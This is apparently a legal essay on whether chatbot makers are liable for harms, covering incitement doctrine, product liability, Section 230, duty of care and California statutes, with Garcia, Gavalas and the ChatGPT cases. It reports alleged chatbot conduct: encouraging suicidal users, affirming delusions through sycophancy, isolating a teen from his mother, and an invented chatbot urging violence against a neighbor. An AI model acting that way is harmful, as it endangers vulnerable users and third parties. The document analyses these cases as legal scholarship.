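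Replies that are each unlikely to cause harm can together cause a great deal of it, as an example with invented rates shows. Suppose that, of 1.35 million people who show signs of suicidal planning in a week, one in a thousand gets a reply that encourages suicide. That is 1,350 people a week, or about 70,000 a year if they are all different people. Suppose also that one in a thousand of these recipients would have attempted suicide that day anyway, and that the reply raises the rate to three in a thousand. There would then be about 210 attempts a year among them instead of 70, so the replies would have caused about 140. Yet no single reply was likely, in the ordinary sense of the word, to produce an attempt, because 997 of every 1,000 recipients would not have attempted suicide that day.

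The same numbers would help a plaintiff prove causation. Of the 210 people who attempted suicide, about 140 would not have done so without the reply. If nothing else distinguished the cases, the chance that the reply caused any given attempt would be two in three. Civil courts generally ask whether a cause is more likely than not, and some have accepted this kind of reasoning in suits over drugs and chemicals. A family could therefore prove that a reply probably caused a death but fail to prove that the reply had been likely to cause one. Nobody has measured the real rates for chatbots, so neither side can make the statistical argument yet.

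A court could avoid this result by letting the seriousness of the harm offset its low probability. The Supreme Court did something like this in *Dennis v. United States* (1951), when it upheld the convictions of Communist Party leaders even though their revolution was far off. The Brandenburg test has no such sliding scale, and bringing one back would weaken protection for radical political speech as well as for chatbots.

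Averages matter less when the transcript shows that the user was in an unusual situation. Very few people who received the words "go in now" would shoot anyone, but the chance is far higher for a man waiting with a rifle outside his former employer's office. The likelihood element is therefore easiest to satisfy in the same conversations that satisfy the imminence element. But if the user was more likely to act because he was already determined before the reply, the chatbot's words may have contributed less to the act.

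A plaintiff's best evidence would be that the user hesitated, as Conrad Roy did before Michelle Carter told him to get back in his truck. A chat log could show the user writing that he has changed his mind, the chatbot urging him on, and the user replying that he will go ahead. An expert could also run the conversation through the same model hundreds of times to find out how often it urges the user on. The judge or jury would still have to decide what the user would have done if the chatbot had replied differently.

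## Product or speech in the current lawsuits

The families suing chatbot companies have mostly argued that the chatbot is a defective product, rather than trying to prove incitement. Under strict product liability, a company that sells a defective product must pay for the harm the defect causes, even if it meant no harm and took reasonable care. The plaintiff has to show that there was a product, that it had a defect, and that the defect caused the injury, which can take months to happen. If a court accepts this approach, the plaintiff does not have to prove the intent and imminence elements of the Brandenburg test.

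Most of these plaintiffs allege a design defect, which is a flaw in a product's design rather than a mistake in making one copy of it. Plaintiffs often prove such a defect by showing that the company could have used a safer design at a reasonable cost. These plaintiffs usually also claim that the company failed to warn of the danger and made negligent design decisions.

A family's lawyer looks for a decision the company made before the conversation began, such as letting a fourteen-year-old sign up without checking his age. The lawyer argues that this decision was the wrongful act and uses the chatbot's messages as evidence of what it led to. Developers reply that a sign-up page does not cause a death. They argue that the plaintiff is complaining about words, and that *Sullivan* does not allow plaintiffs to get around the First Amendment by relabeling the complaint. Courts were separating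 claims about products from claims about ideas long before chatbots existed.

### Mushrooms, charts and video games

In 1988, two mushroom enthusiasts consulted *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, then picked and ate wild mushrooms that made them so ill they needed liver transplants. They sued the book's American publisher, arguing that a guide with wrong information about deadly mushrooms is a defective product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit rejected that argument, treating the book's paper and binding as a product but not its ideas, because the threat of strict liability could make authors and publishers afraid to share what they know.

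The plaintiffs reasonably countered that courts had already held the makers of aeronautical charts strictly liable for errors that led to plane crashes, and that charts are made of information too. The Ninth Circuit answered that a chart is a technical tool, like a compass, whereas the encyclopedia was like a book on how to use a compass. It added that software that "fails to yield the result for which it was designed" might also be a product.

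That aside could help chatbot plaintiffs. Developers publish specifications for how their models should behave, and a model that encourages a suicidal user has failed to work as designed. But the judges were probably thinking of programs that calculate a right or wrong answer, such as a route or a dose. People use chatbots partly as tools of that kind and partly for ideas, as they would use a book.

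*James v. Meow Media* (2002) applied the same distinction to violence. In December 1997, fourteen-year-old Michael Carneal shot at fellow students at his high school near Paducah, Kentucky, killing three girls. Their parents sued the companies behind video games he had played, websites he had visited and a film he had watched. The Sixth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the suit, holding that cassettes and other containers may be products but the ideas they convey are not. It also found that the companies owed the victims no duty of care because Carneal's reaction was too hard to foresee, and warned that liability for the ideas would raise First Amendment problems.

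In another case that year, *Wilson v. Midway Games*, a mother sued after a friend stabbed her thirteen-year-old son to death. She alleged that the maker of *Mortal Kombat* had designed it to addict young players. Families now make a similar claim about chatbots. A federal judge in Connecticut dismissed the suit, attributing the harm to the game's expressive content. The decision shows that alleging addictive design does not automatically turn a complaint about content into one about a product.

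A chatbot has no physical object, such as a cassette, to separate from its ideas. Some judges have adapted the distinction by separating what an app does from what anyone expresses through it. In *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), a Florida trial judge allowed a product claim by a man who said Lyft's ride-hailing app had distracted the driver who hit him. His claim did not depend on any ideas the app conveyed. It is much harder to describe how a chatbot hurt someone without mentioning what it wrote.

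### What happened to Sewell Setzer

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was the first major test of this approach for chatbots. Character Technologies makes Character A.I., an app on which users talk with invented personalities called Characters. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked on an earlier language model at Google. According to Garcia's complaint, they wanted to release that model to the public in 2021 and left to start their own company after Google refused because of its safety policies. The account below relies on the complaint's allegations, as Judge Anne Conway of the federal trial court in Orlando summarized them in her order on the motions to dismiss, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025).

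Sewell Setzer downloaded the app in April 2023, when it was rated in app stores as suitable for children twelve and older. He talked with several Characters, including one that purported to be a licensed therapist, but mostly with Characters based on *Game of Thrones*. Some of these exchanges were romantic or sexual. His mother alleges that he was addicted within a couple of months. He wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without the Character playing Daenerys Targaryen. He spent more time alone in his room, quit the school basketball team and began paying $9.99 a month for the premium version. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed him with anxiety and a mood disorder, and thought social media was to blame.

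On February 23, 2024, his parents took away his phone until the end of the school year. He found it five days later and wrote to the Daenerys Character that he loved her and would come home to her. The Character asked him to come home as soon as possible. When he asked what would happen if he could come home right now, the Character answered, "please do my sweet king." He killed himself moments later.

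Garcia would have had trouble proving that these last lines were incitement, even if a person had said them. They do not mention death. In an earlier exchange, Setzer had promised the Character to "keep living and trying to get back to you," so getting back to her did not always mean dying. An incitement claim would have required a court to decide what "home" meant in the final exchange and whether anyone had intended that meaning. The design claim avoided both questions because the company could be at fault for putting a fourteen-year-old in that conversation, whatever the Character meant.

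### The defense and Judge Conway's order

Character Technologies moved to dismiss in January 2025. According to AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, it argued that the First Amendment barred every claim because users had a right to receive the Characters' speech, which fell into no unprotected category such as incitement. The company cited the suits over Ozzy Osbourne's "Suicide Solution" and the game Dungeons & Dragons, as Courthouse News reported in *Florida judge rules AI chatbots not protected by First Amendment* (2025). It also argued that the app was a service, which would put it outside product liability law. In response, Garcia accused the company of trying to extend free speech from "expressions of human volition" to an unpredictable system that its makers could neither fully examine nor control. Law360 quotes her brief in *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech,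 Mother Contends*.

In May 2025, Judge Conway let all but one of Garcia's claims against Character Technologies go ahead. She agreed that the company could assert its users' rights. People in court can usually assert only their own rights, but the Supreme Court has made exceptions for sellers, including one who challenged a law against selling beer to young men. Conway thought Character Technologies was in a similar position.

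The company then had to show that the Characters' output was speech for users to receive. Conway wrote that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech." They had compared the Characters to video game characters and to people on social media without explaining the relevant similarities. She agreed with the company that Garcia's test of expressive intent belongs to cases about conduct, but reasoned that even pure speech has to be expressive. She also thought that the app resembled the AI moderation tool in Justice Barrett's *Moody* opinion. She was therefore "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech.

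In the third ruling, Conway treated the app as a product only so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app and not from "ideas or expressions within the app." Some of Garcia's complaints concerned what the Characters had written about sex and suicide. Others concerned the app itself, which did not confirm users' ages, offered no way to report a problem or exclude indecent content, and gave the Characters human mannerisms.

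The rest of the order shows that plaintiffs have other routes besides strict liability. Conway allowed the negligence claim because the company had allegedly released something it knew was risky and could control the risk. A claim under Florida's deceptive practices law survived because many Characters allegedly insisted that they were real people. Google stayed in the case because Garcia alleged that it had supplied components of the app and knew of the danger. Google denied making or designing any part of the app. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that Google licensed the app's technology and hired back key engineers. Conway dismissed only one claim against these defendants, for intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because the conduct was aimed at Setzer and not at his mother.

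Conway's argument connecting the features to the death is the weakest part of her order. She reasoned that the harmful conversations were "only possible because of the alleged design defects." Something similar is true of almost any harmful content. Carneal could play violent games only because companies designed and sold them, yet the Sixth Circuit still looked at the ideas in the games. If a plaintiff only has to show that the design made the words possible, the exception for ideas disappears. Conway presumably did not intend that, because she had just quoted *James* with approval.

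The judge also left a tension in her order unresolved. In her First Amendment analysis, she would not say that the Characters' output was expressive. A few pages later, in her product liability analysis, she excluded claims based on "ideas or expressions," which seems to cover the same output. The two rulings can be consistent, since one applies constitutional law and the other Florida tort law. But if a court later found that the output expressed no ideas, it would have little reason to exclude the output from the product.

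### Criticism and settlement

Conway only declined to decide, on the arguments before her, whether AI chat is speech. Garcia's lawyer, Matthew Bergman, overstated the order when he called it the first ruling that AI chat is not speech, and the Courthouse News headline did the same. Davis+Gilbert's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment?* (2025) contrasts her skepticism with *Walters v. OpenAI*, in which a Georgia judge seemed to assume that the First Amendment covers a chatbot's output.

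FIRE, on its page about *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, calls Conway's analysis of the First Amendment "cursory." AEI objects more specifically that Conway relied on a passage that has little to do with users' rights, just after holding that the rights at stake belonged to users, who wanted to receive text. In that passage, Justice Barrett asked whether a platform makes an expressive choice when it delegates the removal of other people's posts, which affects the company's own rights.

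This objection is right, and it makes Conway's delay harder to explain. If the company had claimed the Characters' words as its own speech, evidence about how closely its staff had shaped them would have been relevant. A user's right to receive text does not depend on such evidence. Conway could have decided from the complaint whether that right exists when no human wrote the text, because that is a legal question. In her defense, the question was new and very important, and she thought the company had argued it by analogy without explaining the analogies.

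A federal defendant usually cannot appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case, so no higher court reviewed the order. In January 2026, the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, without disclosing the terms, so neither Conway nor a jury had to decide whether the missing age check, the human mannerisms or the final messages had led to Setzer's death. Other judges may find the order persuasive, but they do not have to follow it.

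### Google's answer in *Gavalas*

The next major federal case involves much more direct messages. Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old Florida man, died by suicide on October 2, 2025, and his father sued Google in California in March 2026. The father alleges that the Gemini chatbot convinced his son that it was a conscious superintelligence, that they were in love, and that he had to lead a war to free it. Gemini also allegedly told him that his father was a foreign intelligence asset. Gavalas planned a "mass casualty" act at the Miami airport, and after it failed, Gemini allegedly urged him to kill himself (ABA Journal, *Google's AI platform incited man's death by suicide and 'mass casualty' attempt*).

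*Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (Mekelburg, Metz and Arroyo, 2026) reports that, according to the suit, Gavalas voiced doubts several times and worried about his family. Gemini allegedly told him to leave goodbye letters and videos. Google says Gemini made clear that it was an AI and referred him to crisis hotlines many times (AI Law Wiki, *Gavalas v Google LLC*, 2026).

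If the allegations are true, these messages come much closer to incitement than anything in *Garcia*, because they urged a hesitating man to kill himself and he then did. The claims are nevertheless for faulty design, negligence and wrongful death. Even with messages like these, a plaintiff has good reason to avoid the incitement test, which would require identifying someone who intended the suicide.

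Google argued against the product claims in its May 2026 motion to dismiss. It said that the complaint criticizes Gemini's design but is really based on what Gemini wrote, according to MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026). It also said that courts have consistently rejected product claims of this kind, partly to avoid hard First Amendment questions about how ideas affect people. Google considers a chatbot's changing output an unsuitable target for product liability, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026).

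The plaintiffs responded in June that "Gemini's outputs are not speech at all," and that Google's dangerous design choices cannot make them speech, according to their brief as quoted in MLex's *Google can't hide behind First Amendment in suicide case, US plaintiffs argue* (2026). They may not need to argue this much, because a judge could accept that the output is speech and still allow a claim about, say, the lack of any limit on how long a delusional user can chat. Their argument also invites a ruling on the question that Conway avoided, and such a ruling would affect many harmless conversations too.

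In July, Google replied that a court cannot base a tort claim on a "hazard" in words and ideas, or on editorial judgments about when Gemini should refuse to answer. It added that the First Amendment protects more than speakers (MLex, *Google files reply in support of dismissing US case* (2026)). The argument about refusals treats a missing safety feature as an editorial decision. But if Google's policy was that Gemini should not encourage suicide, the failure to refuse departed from that decision. The court appears not to have ruled on the motion to dismiss by early December 2026.

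### The coordinated ChatGPT cases

The largest group of suits is in California's state courts. In *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court granted a request to coordinate twelve suits against OpenAI under one judge. The proceeding, JCCP 5431, includes the suit over the killing of Suzanne Adams by her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg. OpenAI supported coordination, while the executor of Adams's estate and the parents of Adam Raine opposed it. On February 3, Murphy also paused all challenges to the complaints until a coordination judge was in place. These cases do not seem to have produced a later decision on the First Amendment defense.

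The Raines filed the earliest of the twelve suits in August 2025, after their sixteen-year-old son died that April. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his mother and that the conversations continued even though OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that ChatGPT directed him more than 100 times to seek help. The allegation about flagged messages suits a product claim well because it describes a working detector that was not connected to anything that would stop the chat.

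Seven other plaintiffs filed the motion for coordination in November 2025. They wrote that all eight suits concerned GPT-4o and harms that occurred in or after April 2025. They listed the features that, they say, made users psychologically dependent:

- a lasting memory that collected intimate details
- human-like mannerisms that suggested empathy
- increased sycophancy
- continual prompting to keep the conversation going
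- availability at all hours

Almost everything on this list describes how the chatbot behaves in general, which helps the plaintiffs keep the focus off individual messages. But *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, in The Volokh Conspiracy, points out that four of the suits also rely on a California law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. The plaintiffs use it to support a claim of negligence per se, in which breaking a safety law counts as carelessness. This claim brings back the difficulties that the design theory avoids, because a jury would have to find that ChatGPT's words encouraged suicide and that somebody acted deliberately. OpenAI could also cite the Minnesota decision that struck down a ban on advising or encouraging suicide.

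More suits are following the same pattern. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, expects other plaintiffs and legislators to use the complaint as a guide. On November 4, 2026, lawyers for a thirteen-year-old girl sued Google over Gemini, which had appeared in the search engine on her school laptop. EdTech Law Center, which represents her, describes the suit in *Emma v. Google* (2026). The suit alleges that Gemini diagnosed her with severe disorders, helped her plan her suicide and coached her to hide her distress, without alerting her school or parents. She is suing for design defect and negligence, and under a California law on companion chatbots that took effect in 2026. That law gives her a clearer basis for a claim than a jury's view of whether the design was safe enough, but Google can still challenge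 the law under the First Amendment.

### Section 230

Internet companies often escape liability for harmful words under Section 230, a 1996 federal law that bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. The law has so far played only a minor part in the chatbot suits. Judge Conway's order does not mention it. OpenAI listed Section 230 among its defenses in its answer to the Raines' complaint, according to news reports.

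Developers would have trouble invoking Section 230 because nobody else provided the chatbot's reply. At a Supreme Court argument in 2023, Justice Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 would not cover text that an AI generates. A developer could answer that its model only repackages information from the web or from the user. That might be true when the model summarizes a news article, but it is much less plausible when the model writes a love letter to a fourteen-year-old. The defense also conflicts with any claim that the output is the developer's own speech, since the company would have to say that the words came from somebody else.

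Section 230 has protected social media companies even against some design claims. In 2023, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers considered many alleged defects in Facebook, TikTok and other platforms. She allowed claims about weak age checks and parental controls to proceed. She held that Section 230 blocked others, including one about the lack of default time limits, because those features affected how the platforms published users' posts. A chatbot company that doesn't publish other people's posts could not easily make the same argument.

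### Which defects depend on the words

Gonzalez Rogers's method of taking the alleged defects one at a time suits chatbots better than an overall ruling on whether a chatbot is a product. A useful test is whether the plaintiff could still call the feature defective if the chatbot had discussed only algebra. The table ranks six alleged defects from least to most dependent on what the chatbot wrote.

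| Alleged defect | Example | How far the claim depends on the words |
|---|---|---|
| No age check | A child signs up as an adult | Very little |
| No session limit | A user chats through the night | Very little |
| Memory | The app saves a user's fears and uses them later | Partly |
| Human-like persona | The app shows dots as if someone were typing | Partly, depending on the feature |
| Flattery | The chatbot calls a reckless plan brave | Mostly |
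| Failure to stop | The chat goes on after a user describes a suicide plan | Almost entirely |

An app can check users' ages without anyone reading their conversations. The First Amendment still applies to the claim, because a duty to keep children out also restricts what they can read. The Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors in *Brown* for that reason. In 2025, however, it upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to verify their visitors' ages. Garcia's complaint about sexual conversations is closer to the Texas case, while her complaint about a Character that asked for loyalty is closer to *Brown*. Age checks would not have protected Gavalas, who was an adult, and only two of the eight suits in the California motion involve minors.

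A company can enforce a session limit simply by timing the conversation. The best argument for one is OpenAI's admission that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, which is a technical fault that worsens with use. But adults do not normally expect a company to decide when they have read enough, and a jury may not see a missing limit as a defect unless it already thinks the conversation was harmful.

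Memory is neutral in that the software can store a shellfish allergy as easily as a delusion. In her testimony to the Senate, Garcia (2025) objected to memory that "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids." Collecting such a profile might itself be wrong as an invasion of privacy. But to connect it to a death, the plaintiff has to show that the stored information made the chatbot's replies more dangerous, and a jury can judge that only by reading the replies.

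The persona's features deserve different treatment. Typing dots convey only the false idea that someone is typing. The "uhm"s and stutters that Garcia described are words of a sort, but they add no opinion or information that a user would miss. A Character's statement that it is a real person is plainly content, but it may still support a legal claim because the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech. Whether a line spoken in character counts as commercial speech is debatable, and the answer may depend on whether the user asked sincerely or as part of the story.

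Flattery is hard to classify as product or speech because a developer causes it without choosing any of the flattering sentences. The decision to train a model on users' thumbs-up ratings is the same whatever the replies are about. But a jury cannot tell whether a particular reply was flattery without deciding whether it was accurate, since praising a good essay is not a defect. A duty to contradict users would also favor some viewpoints over others, and the Court's decision in *Chiles* suggests that judges would examine such a duty very closely if it covered disputed questions. The duty would be easier to defend when applied to a belief that no reasonable person shares, such as Soelberg's belief that there were computer chips in his brain.

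The claim that a chatbot failed to stop a conversation depends entirely on the conversation's meaning, because the software has no other basis for deciding when to stop. This is why Google describes refusals as editorial judgments. The plaintiff can reply that the relevant meaning is in the user's messages, and that a duty to end a chat when someone describes a suicide plan does not require anyone to disapprove of the chatbot's ideas. That reply is fairly good when the company's own detector has already identified the danger, as the Raines allege. It is weaker if the plaintiff argues that the company should have built a better detector, because stricter detection will also cut off some users who are discussing a novel or a dead friend.

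Even the defects at the top of the table leave the plaintiff with a causation problem. A missing age check may have let Setzer into the app, but his mother says he died because of his attachment to a Character, which developed through their messages. *James* and *Wilson* hurt plaintiffs most on this point, because both courts traced the harm to the content. Plaintiffs can partly avoid this problem by suing for other injuries as well. A boy who loses sleep, quits basketball and hides in his room may have suffered from the amount of use, whatever the Characters wrote. A jury could compensate that harm without judging the messages. But that harm would be much smaller, and it is not the main reason families are suing.

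### The SB 976 ruling and its limits

A recent decision on social media gives plaintiffs their best authority for treating flattery as design. California's SB 976 forbids social media companies to give minors "addictive feeds," meaning feeds that choose posts using information about the user, unless a parent consents. It also limits minors to an hour of such feeds a day by default. On August 6, 2026, federal judge Edward Davila refused a request from Meta, TikTok and Google, which owns YouTube, to block the law as it applied to them.

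Davila found that the companies had not shown, at this stage, that their feeds were expressive. They had argued that a feed conveys the message that the user will find these posts interesting. Davila answered that this is "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests" (quoted in EPIC 2026). EPIC, a privacy group that had filed a brief supporting the law, considers removing hate speech expressive, but not ranking posts by whatever keeps people watching. The *Moody* majority had not ruled out this distinction.

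Mike Masnick, who runs the technology site Techdirt, strongly disagrees. In *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), he objects that Davila based a ruling on a question the Supreme Court had deliberately left open and on Justice Barrett's speculation about it. The article's full title adds that recommending speech is now unprotected. That result seems odd, since removing a post and moving it to the bottom of a feed can have almost the same effect. A commercial motive doesn't settle whether recommendations are protected either. The First Amendment protects a tabloid whose editor prints whatever sells, although that editor at least knows what is in the paper.

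A plaintiff could compare a sycophantic chatbot to a mirror and argue that training a model on approval ratings is not an expressive choice, so it can be the basis of a design claim. This argument would help most against a developer that claims the chatbot's output as its own speech.

It would help less against a claim based on users' rights. If a feed stops being personalized, every post stays on the platform for anyone who looks for it. But a chatbot's reply does not exist until the model generates it, so a restriction on what the model generates prevents the text from existing. The reply also conveys much more than a prediction about the user's interests. "Your mother is spying on you" is a statement about the world, even if the model generated it only because the user already believed it.

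SB 976 also applies whatever the posts are about. A company can comply by turning off personalization or getting a parent's consent, and no official needs to read the feed. But a jury in a wrongful death case would read the whole transcript, and the worst messages would probably influence its view of the design. The judge could tell jurors to consider the training method and not the ideas in the replies. But training on approval ratings can hurt a user only by changing what the chatbot writes, so jurors would still have to consider those messages to decide whether the training caused the death.

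## What each legal category would require of developers

In an invented case, a man tells a general-purpose chatbot that his neighbor, whom he names, comes into his house at night and is slowly poisoning his dog. None of this is true, but the chatbot agrees with him for six weeks. In the fifth week, the developer's software flags the conversation for possible violence, but nobody looks at it. In the sixth week, the man writes that the police won't listen and that somebody has to stop the neighbor. The chatbot replies that he is right, that the neighbor must be stopped, and that he may be the only person who can do it. Two days later, he attacks the neighbor with a hammer. The neighbor survives with a brain injury and sues the developer.

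Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a similar case from a real lawsuit, which alleges that ChatGPT fueled a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then wrote her a plan for killing him.

What the developer should have done depends on which rule the court applies. The table compares four rules, using California's SB 243 as the example of a statute. SB 243 has been in force since January 2026 and covers companion chatbots, meaning those that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations.

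| | Brandenburg test | Negligence, if there is a duty | Strict product liability | SB 243 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Don't train the model to urge crimes | Use reasonable methods to reduce flattery and agreement with delusions | Use a safer design if one is feasible | No specific method |
| Testing before release | Nothing | Test for foreseeable failures, including in long conversations | No separate duty, but the developer pays for defects it missed | Nothing |
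| Long conversations | Nothing | Monitor known problems at a reasonable cost | Add limits or stronger safeguards if feasible | Remind known minors every three hours to take a break |
| Warnings | Nothing | Warn of dangers that users would not expect | The same | Disclose that the chatbot is AI if users could be misled |
| Intervention | Nothing | Act on flags and credible reports | Build in an automatic response if feasible | Refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services |
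| What the developer may ignore | Harm it does not intend | Risks it could not foresee or reasonably reduce | In many states, harm that no feasible design would have prevented | Violence against other people |

### Under the incitement test

The first column is almost empty because the Brandenburg test requires purpose. The chatbot's last reply names no time and no particular act, and nobody at the company wanted the attack. Adding the word "tonight" would make the reply specific enough, but the company would still lack the required purpose. Volokh reached a similar conclusion in a post on Reason about laws that punish only the purposeful distribution of information that helps people commit crimes. He wrote that an AI company would be immune unless the employees responsible for the software were deliberately trying to promote the crimes.

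A developer that worried only about incitement could leave the flagged conversation unread. That might even be safer, because an employee who read it could acquire the specific knowledge that Justice Kagan suggested may be enough for incitement.

Companies have other reasons to prevent harm, including public embarrassment. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, months before Adam Raine's parents sued. But embarrassment works best when many users notice a fault at once, and only the man in this example saw what the chatbot was telling him.

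### Whether the developer owes the neighbor a duty

Negligence would give the neighbor a better chance. He would have to show that the developer owed him a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused his injury. He would also have to overcome the many decisions that apply the First Amendment to negligence claims about speech.

The law professor Jane Bambauer focuses on duty in her 2023 essay "Negligent AI Speech," published in the *Journal of Free Speech Law*. She explains that without a duty, a claim fails early, even if the plaintiff could prove carelessness and causation. She divides the cases by who gets hurt. In one group, a chatbot gives its user information that leads to the user's own injury. In another, the user injures somebody else, as in the neighbor's case.

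Courts would decide largely by analogy whether a developer owes a duty. In a review on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss new scholarship, Margot Kaminski lists several analogies from Bambauer's essay. A chatbot might be like a book, whose publisher usually owes readers no duty to check the contents. It might also be like a stranger, or like a doctor or lawyer, who owes clients much more. Bambauer also considers comparing chatbots to "wandering precocious children," whose parents can be liable for poor supervision. She calls this analogy strained but useful, because it might lead courts to examine what a developer has done to find and reduce recurring harms.

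According to *Negligent AI Speech*, from the University of Florida College of Journalism and Communications, Bambauer would start by presuming that courts should treat AI output like Google search results or mass media. That presumption is sensible for a single question about mushrooms, but less convincing after a chatbot has kept track of a man's fears for six weeks and responded to each of them. Bambauer concludes that the existing duty rules could be too broad, too narrow, or both, depending on how courts choose their analogies.

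FIRE's Tyler Tone prefers the comparison to a stranger. Tone's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (2026) cites *Yania v. Bigan* (1959), in which a coal operator taunted a visitor into jumping into a trench full of water, where he drowned. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that the operator was not liable for the taunting, because an adult "in full possession of all his mental faculties" can decide for himself what to make of such words. The man with the hammer was not in full possession of his faculties, and his messages showed it. The neighbor, unlike the visitor in *Yania*, never saw the chatbot's advice and had no chance to reject it.

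A better precedent for the neighbor is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. Prosenjit Poddar, a psychiatric outpatient, told his doctors that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff, and he later did. The California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect an identifiable person once they determine, or should have determined, that a patient poses a serious threat to that person. Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, counts 29 states that require therapists to warn or protect and 17 more that permit it. She argues that courts could extend a narrow version of the duty to AI companies, and that the duty would be easier to apply to them because chatbots have weaker confidentiality obligations.

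The case fits *Tarasoff* in one important respect, because the man had named his neighbor. But the duty in *Tarasoff* belongs to a clinician who has examined the patient, and Lior concedes that even clinicians predict violence poorly. A moderator who reads a few pages of a chat will usually do worse. The comparison also supports a duty to respond to the flag in week five much more than a duty to read everyone's conversations to find such cases.

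If the court finds a duty, the developer has to take reasonable care, which need not prevent every bad reply. It would probably have to test how the model responds to delusions over many messages, because the danger is now well known. It would also need a process for dealing with serious flags. It could defend itself by showing that it used good methods and that a more sensitive detector would have cost too much or interfered with too many harmless chats. Volokh objects in *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that this weighing of costs and benefits is too vague a standard for speech. He relies on *James*, in which the Sixth Circuit said that strict scrutiny requires a clear rule to evaluate. A developer cannot know in advance what a jury will find unreasonable, so it has an incentive to be more cautious than the law requires.

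### If the chatbot is a defective product

Product liability generally protects injured bystanders as well as customers, so the neighbor could use it too. He would argue that a chatbot is defectively designed if it agrees with a delusion for six weeks. The developer could not defend itself by showing that it had taken care.

Courts use two main tests for a design defect. One compares the risks of the design with those of a feasible alternative, which can look much like negligence. The other asks whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. The second test is worse for developers because a plaintiff may not need to propose a better design. A woman suing OpenAI as Jane Doe over her former boyfriend's harassment relies on this test, according to The Volokh Conspiracy. But it is hard to apply to a chatbot because consumers, who expect a car's brakes to work every time,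 have probably learned to expect some bad answers from an AI model.

The neighbor could suggest several alternative designs for the comparison. The developer could have trained the model to acknowledge the man's fear without confirming that anyone was poisoning his dog. It could have added a second model to check replies in very long conversations, or made the software switch to a more cautious model once a flag appeared. Kaminski's review on Jotwell describes a similar list that another scholar, Nina Brown, wrote for defamation. Brown's examples of defective design include training on data full of falsehoods, putting sensational content ahead of accuracy, and failing to test the system.

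An on-screen warning that the chatbot can make mistakes would do little to protect the developer from liability. Courts generally do not accept a warning in place of a safer design that was reasonably available. A warning is especially useless to people who are not using the product, such as the neighbor, who never saw the screen. A man with a fixed delusion might see the warning every day and think it applied only to other people's questions.

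Developers would answer that the defect consists of words. Tone describes a suit against Netflix over a series that depicted a teenager's suicide. The family blamed the recommendation algorithm, but the court replied, "Without the content, there would be no claim." Without the content, there would be no claim in the neighbor's case either. A judge who followed *Garcia* in separating design from content would still have to decide whether a habit of agreement is design or content. In *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*, Bambauer criticizes much of the *Garcia* ruling but thinks this separation seems correct. However, the app features she mentions are age checks and controls over indecent content, neither of which would have helped the neighbor.

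Strict liability also affects who can afford to build chatbots. In a Reason post about defamation, Volokh points out that new companies may stay out of the market because they may lack the resources to bear the risk of litigation. He adds that this is true of all design defect liability, and that the law does not try to encourage innovation by exempting the makers of driverless cars.

### What the statutes add

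SB 243 gives developers much clearer instructions than a jury would. An operator of a companion chatbot must have a protocol to keep it from producing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm, and must publish the details on its website. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made. Someone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

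But the law would barely protect the neighbor. The protocol deals with harm to the user, so a company could comply fully while its chatbot encouraged the user to hurt someone else. The three-hour reminder applies only to users the operator knows are minors. A law written for one kind of harm is easier to follow and to defend in court, but it doesn't cover harms the legislature didn't consider.

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced in September 2025, is one of two bills in Congress that would cover more. It would define AI systems as products and let injured people and state and federal officials sue developers for defective design or failure to warn. This would settle the dispute over whether a chatbot is a product, but Congress cannot remove a First Amendment defense by defining chatbots as products.

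The GUARD Act, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a month later, would bar companies from offering AI companions to minors and require them to verify users' ages. As introduced, it would also punish anyone who makes a chatbot available while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it encourages suicide, self-harm or "imminent physical or sexual violence." For violence, the bill keeps the Brandenburg test's imminence requirement but requires only recklessness instead of purpose. The neighbor's case would still be difficult because the chatbot did not specify a time.

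### Behavior rules and test results as evidence

Under both tort rules, a plaintiff can use documents that developers publish voluntarily. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave, and in October 2025 OpenAI extended its guidance on self-harm to cover signs of delusion and mania. Under that guidance, the model should acknowledge distress without reinforcing unfounded beliefs. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should likewise avoid flattery and not encourage reliance that is bad for the user.

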